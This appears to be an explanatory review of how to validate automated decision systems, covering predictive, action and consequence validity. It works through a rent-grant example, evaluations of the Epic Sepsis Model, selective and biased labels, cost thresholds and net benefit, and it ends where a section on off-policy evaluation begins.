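# Continuous validation of deployed automated decision systems: predictions, actions and consequences

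## What it means for a decision system to be valid

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about individual cases, whether or not a person confirms them. Banks use such systems to approve loans, hospitals to spot patients who may be developing sepsis, schools to find pupils at risk of dropping out, and courts to help judges decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Some systems only automate rules that officials used to apply by hand, and *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) gives the allocation of welfare benefits as an example. Other systems learn from past records to forecast something about a person, and an organisation then acts on the forecast.

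A system is valid, roughly, when it is fit for how people use it. This is hard to establish for a forecasting system, because a good forecast can lead to a bad decision, and a decision that looked sensible can leave people no better off.

### From case to outcome

Four variables describe an automated decision system. X is everything the system records about a case, which may be a person or a household. R is the prediction, D the action, and Y the outcome that follows. In lending, X is a credit history, R a probability of default, D the approval and the interest rate, and Y whether the borrower defaults within two years. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in health care, education and criminal justice, and defines the prediction as R(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases with the features X.

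They also put a step called assessment between R and D, in which somebody sorts the scores into categories such as "high risk", usually with a threshold. In a hospital, for example, the system pages a nurse when a score is above the threshold. Whoever picks the threshold decides much of which cases get which action, so it makes sense to count the threshold as part of the policy, meaning the written or learned rule that maps a case to an action.

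R has no direct effect on Y. Telling a caseworker that a household has a 30% chance of losing its home doesn't affect the household until somebody acts on the number. Acting may change Y, so each case has two possible outcomes, Y(1) if the household gets help and Y(0) if it doesn't. Only one of them happens and can be recorded, and the absence of the other causes much of the difficulty in validating these systems.

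### Three questions about the same system

A decision system has predictive validity if its predictions match what later happens in the population where it operates. It has action validity if it chooses the right action given what the organisation knew, the harm errors would cause and the rules that apply. It has consequence validity if using it leads to better outcomes, side effects included, than would have occurred without it. The three kinds of validity require very different work to check.

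| Level | Data it needs | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive validity | Predictions stored when the system made them, and later outcomes for a sample that represents everyone it scores | The length of the forecast: a year for a 12-month risk |
| Action validity | A log of cases and actions, the rules in force, a stated goal with its costs, and an estimate of what each action does for each kind of case | Days for a breach of a rule; as long as a study takes if nobody has estimated the effects |
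| Consequence validity | Outcomes for comparable cases handled without the system, and for other people whom the decisions touch | The time needed for the outcome to appear in both groups; longer for slow side effects |

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a rental-assistance model whose developers spent September 2022 to August 2023 comparing its predictions with what actually happened. They planned to measure the effect of the assistance later, in a randomised trial.

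Action validity depends on whether a choice was justified when it was made, so one bad outcome doesn't refute it. An event soundly forecast at 20% still happens one time in five. An action based on an accurate forecast can also be unjustified. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of an employer whose software accurately predicts how long staff stay in a job. The employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. But people also leave jobs because of working conditions and better offers, so the software doesn't measure diligence, and its accuracy doesn't show that rejecting the applicant was right.

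### A hundred grants for two hundred households

An invented example shows the gap between prediction and action. A city has 100 rent grants and 200 households that might become homeless within a year. The households fall into two groups of 100.

| | Risk without a grant | Risk with a grant | Cases prevented by 100 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 27% | 3 |
| Group B | 20% | 8% | 12 |

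Perhaps the households in group A owe far more than a grant covers, while those in group B would be in trouble if they missed one wage payment. The city's software has no data on this difference. It gives each household a perfectly calibrated risk score. Without a grant, exactly 30% of the households scored at 30% would become homeless, as would exactly 20% of those scored at 20%.

Without grants, the city should expect 50 households to lose their homes, 30 from group A and 20 from group B. If it ranks households by risk, every grant goes to group A and the total falls to 47. If it gives the grants to group B instead, the total falls to 38. Even choosing households at random would do better than ranking by risk, since about 50 grants would go to each group and prevent 1.5 + 6 = 7.5 cases on average. If the city wants as few people as possible to become homeless, the predictions are valid,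 but giving grants to the households at highest risk is not a valid action. A better risk model wouldn't help, because the scores already match the risks exactly.

The city ranked households by risk, E[Y(0) | X], which is the expected outcome without help. It needed to rank them by E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected reduction in harm from helping. Raji and colleagues compare these two kinds of targeting and use an umbrella to show when the difference disappears. Everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry, so a rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A risk prediction is not enough to decide who should get a rent grant, because the grant's effect varies between households and nobody knows it in advance. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives a stronger result in a theoretical model, where predicting the outcome never yields the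 most useful policy unless a single decisive action improves the outcome.

The example has a real counterpart in the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American cities adopted to prioritize people for scarce housing support. It scores vulnerability, meaning the chance of returning to homelessness without further help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the questionnaire takes about an hour of sensitive questions, that evaluations found it may miss the full vulnerability of some people, and that its developer eventually announced that cities should phase it out. Those evaluations concern the quality of the score. Even a better questionnaire wouldn't show whether the people with the highest scores are the ones housing support helps most.

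There is still a serious case for serving group A, because many people think help should go first to those in the worst position. The same paper accepts that this can be a good reason to target by risk, but calls for organisations to choose it openly. In the rent example, preventing 3 cases in group A outweighs preventing 12 in group B only if the city values keeping a group A household housed more than four times as highly as keeping a group B household housed. Some cities might accept that, or might have a law that requires helping the neediest first, and then the same grants to the same households would be the right action. Settling action validity therefore requires a stated goal as well as data.

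Consequence validity also requires a comparison with what the city did before, which the table above leaves out. Suppose the city used to hold a lottery. Switching to the risk ranking then causes an average of 4.5 extra cases of homelessness a year, even though no grant harms the household that receives it. Giving grants to group B first should instead prevent 4.5 more cases a year than the lottery did. That gain might not appear if caseworkers ignored the list, or if a grant only helped one household outbid another for the same flat. The city's choice may then have been right given what it knew, but the system would still have failed the people it was meant to help.

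### Validation and monitoring

Validation means finding out whether a system is fit for a particular use, whereas monitoring means noticing that something has changed. Writers on machine learning don't always separate the two. The survey *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) treats "continuous validation" as one branch of monitoring, made up of checks on whether a model has its intended effect in the world. The other branch, "continuous verification", includes checks on data quality and on drift, which is change in the cases or in how their features relate to the outcome.

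The distinction matters because a system can pass one kind of check and fail the other. Under the risk ranking, the mix of households is stable from year to year, the scores stay calibrated, and the grants go to the highest scores, as intended. The city's dashboard therefore raises no alarm, even though the city prevents 3 cases a year when it could prevent 12. The policy was wrong from the first day, so there was no change to detect. An alarm can also go off when the right policy is still the same. If twice as many households from group B applied next year, the mix of cases would shift sharply, but the grants should still go to group B.

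Monitoring is most useful for deciding when to validate a system again. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) recommends using drift detection this way for digital twins, which are virtual models that have to stay faithful to a changing machine or plant. One of its reasons applies directly to automated decision systems. A predictive model's error may be only weakly related to how well the whole system performs, so a fixed limit on that error is a poor test of the system's fitness.

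### Where the words come from

Predictive, action and consequence validity are a way of organizing older ideas, most of which come from educational and psychological testing. The three don't appear to form an established scheme under those names.

*Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* recounts that testers in the first half of the twentieth century mostly treated validity as a number, the correlation between a test's scores and some other measure. For an admissions test, that measure might be students' later grades, and a high correlation was evidence of predictive validity regardless of how the university used the scores.

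In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test developer Educational Testing Service, distinguished the scientific question of whether a test adequately measures what people take it to measure from the ethical question of whether a proposed use of the test is appropriate. Answering the ethical question requires appraising the social consequences of that use. By 1995 he had combined both questions in one concept. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, published that year, treats validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the "interpretations and actions" that people base on scores. Because the same score may mean different things in different groups and settings, Messick also called validation "a continuing process".

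Messick wanted consequences to count as evidence about what a score means, and in 1995 he explicitly rejected the idea that they form a separate type of validity. Later writers often credit him with that separate type, called consequential validity, and *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, does too. Messick also limited which consequences count. Harm counts against a test's validity when it comes from a flaw in the test, such as needlessly wordy questions that make poor readers do badly in science. If a sound test reveals a real difference between groups and people suffer for it, he regarded that as a problem of social policy. Some of his colleagues thought that even this made the word "validity" cover too much.

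By Messick's limit alone, the nine cases that the city fails to prevent seem to be a problem with the rent grant policy rather than the risk score, which measures risk perfectly. But Messick also required evidence that a score is relevant and useful for its purpose. The city's use of the score fails this requirement, because a risk score is poor evidence of who gains from a grant. Consequence validity, as defined above, is a simpler test than anything Messick proposed. A system fails it if people end up worse off than they would have been without the system, whatever the cause.

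The transfer to algorithms came with Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. For them a system is valid when it does what it purports to do, and they sort the threats by what fails to line up:

- The features may have no plausible link to the outcome, as when software claims to read criminality from a face.
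- The recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters. Courts want to know about reoffending, but the data show re-arrest, which also depends on whom the police stop.
- The people in the data may differ from the people the system will score.

Coston and colleagues illustrate predictive validity with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child maltreatment by the risk that the child will later be removed from home. The tool's evaluators showed that children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries, and argued that removal is therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. Coston and colleagues put fairness and other values in a separate category from validity, and the longer-term consequences of deployment under reliability, so their definition of validity excludes most of what consequence validity covers. They insist, however, that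 validity comes first, because it makes little sense to ask whether a model is fair when it predicts the wrong thing.

They also warn that outcomes recorded under past decisions can mislead a model about whom to help. Coston gives a medical example in an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Asthmatic patients looked less prone to pneumonia in hospital records because they had received better care. A model trained on those records might advise withholding the care that kept them well. The rent grants would mislead a model in the same way. After a year of sending every grant to group B, the city's records would show 8% of those households becoming homeless, compared with 30% in group A. A new model that ignored the grants would rate group B as low risk.

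## The case for validating the prediction

Some decisions need only a good forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It contrasts this with an official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, who needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

The argument has a short mathematical form. Let π be the payoff, which depends on both the action D and the outcome Y. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

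dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂D)

The first term is the direct value of the action. It depends on Y, because an umbrella is only worth carrying if it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term is the value of the action's effect on Y, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so the second term is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no direct value, so any value it has must come from the second term.

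Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as their real example. About 500,000 people on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, have a joint replaced each year. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation makes little sense for somebody who will die soon afterwards. They fitted a model to 65,395 operations from 2010 and used it to predict deaths among 32,695 other patients. They counted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, leaving out the first month because the operation itself might have caused those deaths. In that period, 4.2% of all patients died, compared with 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. For the riskiest 1%, the paper's text gives a death rate of 56% and its table gives 43.5%, which is still about ten times the average.

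They then simulated reallocating operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to other eligible patients, starting with those at median risk. Across Medicare, this would prevent 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation prevented, so someone still has to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

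A forecast can largely settle the decision about surgery because doctors already know that the operation helps people who live long enough afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked that signs of likely benefit, such as the number of visits to a doctor for joint pain, didn't vary significantly with predicted mortality. The rent grants would fail a similar check, since they prevent four times as many cases in the lower-risk group. An organisation therefore has to find out whether a decision needs only a forecast.

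Prediction still matters when the effect of an action varies. An action can't prevent more harm than would have happened without it, so the expected benefit, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], can't exceed the risk, E[Y(0) | X]. In group B, 100 grants prevent 12 cases of homelessness and could prevent at most 20. If a bad model predicted a 5% risk for that group, the city would conclude that 100 grants could prevent at most 5 cases, and it might never offer grants to that group.

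Checking a forecast also takes little work. An organisation only has to compare stored scores with later outcomes, which it can do every month without withholding help from anyone or changing any decisions.

### Testing a forecast

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to people who have the outcome than to people who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.75 means that if one person who had the outcome and one who didn't are picked at random, the model gives the first person the higher score 75% of the time, with ties counting as half. It doesn't mean that 75% of the predictions are right. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

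The city's risk score has an AUC of only 0.57. Without grants, 50 households become homeless and 150 don't, which makes 7,500 pairs of one household that loses its home and one that doesn't. The score ranks the household that loses its home higher in 2,400 pairs, lower in 1,400 and equal in 3,700. It matches the risk in each group exactly, but it doesn't distinguish the households within a group that will lose their homes from those that won't.

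Calibration, or how closely the scores match how often the outcome happens, needs a separate test. Suppose a vendor offers the city a rival score, and the city tests both on one year of data from before it had any grants to give.

| Group | Households | Became homeless | City's score | Rival score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 30% (30 expected) | 40% (40 expected) |
| B | 100 | 20 | 20% (20 expected) | 10% (10 expected) |
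| Both | 200 | 50 | 50 expected | 50 expected |

Both scores rank group A first, so they have the same AUC, and both predict the right total. The rival's errors appear only when the city checks each level of risk separately. These errors would matter because, by the rival's figures, grants to group B could prevent at most 10 cases, when they actually prevent 12. In practice, the check sorts scores into bands and needs plenty of cases in each, because with 100 households at a true risk of 30%, chance alone can produce anything from about 21 to 39 cases.

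Errors can cancel out across groups of people as well as across levels of risk, so evaluators repeat both tests separately by age, sex, race and any other division that matters to the decision.

The remaining test is to try the model in a new place and on cases that arrived after training. A model can keep its AUC in a new place but lose its calibration, because the outcome may be rarer there. *Against Predictive Optimization* cites the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool based on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's risk thresholds are badly off and courts detain too many people.

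### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic claimed the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, it alerted on 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. The model caught 33% of the sepsis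 cases, compared with the 18% that the same number of random alerts would have caught. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, all but 183 had received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers agreed that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and have little clinical meaning. Epic replied in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but on the same scores it can only increase the number of missed patients.

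The model's measured accuracy also depends on when it makes its predictions. Becker's Hospital Review reported on a later Michigan study in which the model's accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspected that the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions. That is plausible, because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A score based partly on a doctor's suspicion can look accurate while giving the doctor no new information. Epic pointed to hospitals that had published good results with the model under other workflows.

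Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records, and it is clearly better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had switched to the new one but kept the old one running in the background. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

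Two other evaluations ran the new version without showing clinicians the scores. They are *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) and the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

| Evaluation of version 2 | Encounters | Model | AUC per patient | AUC per prediction |
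|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 227,091 | Adapted to each site | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.86 (sepsis within 4 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Trained locally | 0.89 | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | Epic's standard version | 0.86 | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |

The last two columns measure different things. A per-patient AUC is generally based on the highest score in each stay, whereas a per-prediction AUC is based on every score and whether sepsis soon followed it. The per-prediction AUC is closer to what nurses and doctors experience. Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and about 24 when they counted predictions. Silencing the alert for eight hours after it went off, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later warnings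 that mattered. Some of the gap between their 0.62 and the other results must come from using a model that nobody had adapted to the hospitals, so 0.62 should not be taken as the model's performance everywhere.

The share of correct alerts is low because few patients develop sepsis and the model wrongly flags many of the rest. At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of other patients. Of every 1,000 patients there, about 41 developed sepsis, so it flagged 25 of them and 163 of the other 959. Only 13% of the flagged patients therefore had sepsis, even though the model's AUC was 0.82.

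Results vary most by age. Tuttle and colleagues report an AUC of 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. The alert went off for almost a third of the older patients without sepsis and less than 1% of the younger ones. The model caught between 57% and 63% of cases in each racial group. A pooled AUC can also overstate a model's performance by including easy comparisons. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 for a population in which two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted to the hospital from there, the AUC was 0.75.

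The four health systems in the 2026 study would have needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to each catch 60% of cases, so one hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. Hospitals also can't treat a score of 60 as a 60% risk. The Michigan evaluation had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, without which the model can't produce a reliable score that early.

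*Against Predictive Optimization* reports that Epic stopped selling its original one-size-fits-all tool after the bad publicity. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic's figures, and 95 were using the second.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these tests require the outcome to appear in the records eventually, and often it doesn't. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have committed a crime if released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

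Missing outcomes cause bias when the people who made the past decisions knew something that the software doesn't. For example, a loan officer interviews 100 applicants with identical files and refuses the 40 who seem evasive. Of the 60 who get loans, 6 default. Of the 40 refused, 12 would have defaulted, but the bank has no record of that. A model trained on the bank's data gives such applicants a 10% risk of default, and on those data it is perfectly calibrated. If the bank then replaces the interviews with the model and lends to all 100, 18% of them will default.

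The simplest partial remedy is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same file, but in this example that gives the same wrong answer of 10%. Calculating limits on the true rate avoids that assumption. If none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the true rate is 6%, and if all of them would have, it is 46%, a range usually too wide to settle a decision.

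If applicants are assigned to officers at random, differences between officers can narrow the bounds on the default rate among refused applicants. Suppose one officer approves 60 of 100 applicants and sees 6 defaults. A more lenient officer approves the same kinds of applicants plus 20 more, and sees 10 defaults among 80 loans. The extra 20 borrowers then account for 4 defaults, a rate of 20%. Both officers refuse the last 20 applicants, so nothing is known about them. The most reliable remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the bank would otherwise refuse. This costs money because the bank expects about 30% of them to default. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data.

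Bail research shows how much depends on validating the prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report that using an algorithm's predictions instead of judges' could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while lowering the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. This claim requires estimating what detained defendants would have done if released, and the paper lists unbiased estimates of such counterfactuals among the requirements for getting value from machine learning.

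The rent grants hide outcomes in a similar way. Once every household in group A has a grant, the city sees 27 of them become homeless and can no longer check its score's prediction that 30 would without help. A difference of 3 in 100 is well within chance, so the city couldn't tell whether its score was still right. Later retraining on these records raises the separate problem that the system's own actions change its accuracy.

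### Outcomes that the records get wrong

Label bias arises when the recorded outcome measures the wrong thing. The best-known case, which Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors studied in 2019, is an algorithm that an American health system used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, recounts their findings. The developers wanted to identify patients with great health needs but trained the software to predict health costs. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick patients of other races. The software therefore underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from the programme.

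More accurate predictions wouldn't have helped, because a model could predict costs perfectly, with excellent calibration for Black and white patients alike, and still send help to the wrong people. Every test described above compares scores with recorded outcomes, so when the same faulty label is used for both training and testing, they can't detect the fault. Finding it takes a second measure of what matters, in this case patients' health. The chapter adds a less charitable possibility, that the health system simply wanted to reduce its costs, in which case the problem would have been the goal rather than the label.

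In the rent example, suppose the city counts a household as homeless only if it enters a shelter, and 10 of the 20 group B households that lose their homes move in with relatives. The city therefore records only 10 cases in group B. The rival vendor's mistaken score of 10% looks perfectly calibrated for that group, and the city's correct 20% looks twice as high as it should be.

Sepsis labels have a related weakness. The standard research definition, Sepsis-3, requires that clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated counts as not having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis. The share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The label may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended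 treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real cases. On average, they recommended antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, so a model that warns two hours before the label could still be five hours later than the clinicians' recommendation.

### The critique of predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*. By predictive optimization they mean using machine learning to predict an individual's future and deciding about that person on the strength of the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child welfare. They conclude that any such system should count as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven recurring flaws:

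- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision, or the decision can change the outcome.
- The recorded target differs from what the organisation cares about.
- The training data differ from the cases the system meets in use.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately by any method.
- Performance differs between groups, and adjusting the algorithm doesn't repair the underlying inequality.
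- People can't effectively contest a decision, and giving them a proper way to do so uses up the savings from automation.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system. A proposed score for allocating kidneys by expected years of life after a transplant would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since failing younger would have improved their chances.

Better validation of predictions could expose the second, third and fourth flaws, and part of the fifth, but it can't do much about the others. In the Dutch welfare scandal, for example, an algorithm wrongly flagged 30,000 parents as fraudsters, often from incorrect data. The parents had no way to get mistakes corrected, and an excellent AUC would not have changed that.

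The evidence for the fourth flaw is weaker than it looked in 2023. Wang and colleagues illustrate the limits of prediction with the Epic model's AUC of 0.63, but the model's second version did much better on the same task at Michigan and elsewhere. Much of the failure was evidently specific to the first version. Their point may hold for events years away, such as dropping out of university, which depend on far more than anyone records at the start.

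The harder question for the critique is what organisations would do instead. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* compares predictive optimization with rules that officials write by hand and finds advantages in each. Hand-written rules can take account of need, desert and other values that are hard to express in a single target. But officials may never say what their rules are for. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which often put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens and seldom explain why. To choose a target for a model, the authorities would have to state their aim, and they could then measure how well the model predicted it. This answers the complaint about targets well, but it doesn't help people who need to contest a decision.

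According to Liu and colleagues, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) argues that public spending on such tools can have an infinite return, meaning that the tools produce benefits at no net cost to the government. One reason is that a jurisdiction can reuse a model that another has already paid for. The sepsis studies suggest that reuse is more expensive than this implies, because each hospital had to find its own threshold and test the model on its own patients before it could know how useful the alerts were.

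## The case for validating the decision rule

A risk score affects people through what an organisation does with it, such as sending a nurse, refusing a loan or dispatching an investigator, and two organisations can do very different things with the same accurate score. American courts use the same pretrial predictions to decide whom to detain and whom to put on supervised release, which Liu and colleagues describe as anything from electronic monitoring to counselling. Accurate predictions don't show that either use is right, which is the strongest reason to validate the policy itself.

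Companies face the same problem when they try to stop customers leaving. Shteingart, Parush and colleagues (2022) explain in *ML Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* that a company that contacts the customers most likely to leave will waste effort on some who would leave anyway and prompt others to cancel. They cite research in which choosing customers by the effect of contacting them was up to three times as effective. Three is the top of the range, and Shteingart, Parush and colleagues work for an AI company, but their argument holds even if the gain is smaller. A company can also choose the wrong measure of success. If it counts how many of the contacted customers stay, it will score best by contacting people who were never going to leave.

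### From costs to a threshold

Many policies act on every case whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the risk that a case turns out badly. Acting on a case that would have been fine is a false positive, which costs c_FP. Failing to act on a case that turns out badly is a false negative, which costs c_FN. If the other two results cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and not acting has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is cheaper when

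p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose the city with the rent grants can also offer a meeting with a debt adviser to as many households as it likes. It assigns a harm of 1 to a needless meeting and a harm of 9 to not offering one to a household that loses its home, so the risk threshold for an offer is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Group A's risk is 30% and group B's is 20%, so all 200 households get an offer. The city then learns that many people lose a day's wages by attending, and it raises the harm of a needless meeting to 3. The threshold becomes 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25, and the 100 households in group B no longer get an offer, even though the model, its AUC and its calibration haven't changed.

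The formula assumes that the action does equal good in every case that would otherwise turn out badly. That may be roughly true of the meetings, but it isn't true of the grants, which do far more for group B. For grants, the city should compare the cost with the expected reduction in risk. If a grant costs 1 and preventing a case of homelessness is worth 9, the grant is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than 1/9, or about 11 percentage points. Grants lower the risk by 12 points in group B and 3 points in group A, so they are worthwhile only for group B.

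### Net benefit

The same formula can be used in reverse to work out how someone weighs the two kinds of error from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A 5% threshold would imply that he considered it 19 times as bad.

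Decision-curve analysis uses this exchange rate to put a policy's successes and false alarms into one number, the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of cases, TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and p_t is the threshold. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. A model is useful only if its net benefit is greater than both zero and the net benefit of acting on everybody.

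At the city's threshold of 0.25, the risk score selects group A, where 30 households would lose their homes and 70 wouldn't. The net benefit is 30/200 − (70/200) × (1/3) = 0.033. This is equivalent to finding about 3 households in every 100 that need a meeting, without offering any needless meetings. Offering everyone a meeting would have a net benefit of zero, so the score is worth using. At a threshold of 0.10, the score selects everyone, so the city would get the same net benefit, 0.167, by offering everyone a meeting without using the score.

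Net benefit can also reveal errors that don't affect the AUC. The rival vendor's score, which wrongly put group A at 40% and group B at 10%, has the same AUC as the city's. Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a needless meeting, which makes the threshold about 17%. Using the city's score, everyone gets a meeting and the net benefit is 0.10. The rival score leaves out group B, and its net benefit is 0.08. But at a threshold of 25%, both scores select only group A, so the rival's error does no harm. Because people disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a needless meeting, analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds.

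Common measures of accuracy can't replace this calculation. The Brier score, for instance, is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. It doesn't account for how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* warns against using it to judge whether a model would help with a clinical decision.

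### A cost ratio that nobody approved

Every threshold implies a ratio of costs, whether or not anyone chose it. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, make this point about software that approves or declines payments. They set out the costs as a matrix:

| | Payment is legitimate | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 0 | c_FN: the stolen money, liability for it and the cost of investigating |
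| Software declines | c_FP: harm to the customer and lost future business | 0 |

Banks usually estimate the cost of fraud much more carefully than the cost of declining a legitimate payment (c_FP). Fraud losses appear in dollars on a loss statement, but the loss of a customer who is embarrassed at a till and moves to another bank six months later may not be recorded anywhere. A team that tunes the software to reduce fraud losses will therefore tend to set c_FP too low.

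The matrix has no figures, but the city's costs can illustrate the problem. Take 1,000 payments that each have a 15% chance of being fraudulent. If each approved fraud costs 9, approving them all costs 150 × 9 = 1,350. If a wrongly declined payment costs 1, declining them all costs 850, so the software declines them. But if the true cost of a wrongly declined payment is 3, declining them all costs 2,550, and the bank is turning away 850 honest customers at a loss. The fraud catch rate would still look excellent. The software would be correctly applying the costs it was given, and those costs determine how the bank treats its customers, even if its written customer service policy differs.

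Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want somebody outside the model team to approve the two costs, or their ratio, before launch and at every retraining. They would also keep a version history for the costs separate from the model's, so that a change from 1 to 3 is recorded as a change of policy. They don't test this proposal on a working fraud system, but it takes little work and the arithmetic behind it is hard to dispute.

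### Legal and business rules

A policy that minimises cost may still be illegal. Some rules, such as a cap on the size of a grant, apply to single decisions, and an organisation can check every logged action against them the same day. Deadlines work similarly. When an American customer disputes an electronic transfer, Regulation E typically gives the bank ten business days to reach a preliminary finding and 45 days to settle the matter. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a bank could find a software fault on day 30 and still be too late.

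Other rules concern the pattern of decisions. A lender may never record race and still turn down one racial group far more often, because postcode or spending habits stand in for it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Aldridge and Krawciw cite research on American mortgages in which switching from a traditional model to machine learning widened the gaps between racial and ethnic groups. They recommend using the approved costs to compare false positive rates between groups, since assigning a low cost to false positives may mostly harm one group.

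Many firms already use a rules engine, software that blocks any action outside fixed limits. This safeguard is necessary, but a system can optimize for the wrong goal while staying within the limits. For example, sending every rent grant to group A would not break any rule about eligibility or amounts.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

To compare policies by their results, an organisation needs to know what would have happened under a policy it didn't use. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from data logged under another policy, so the organisation can screen candidate policies before release.

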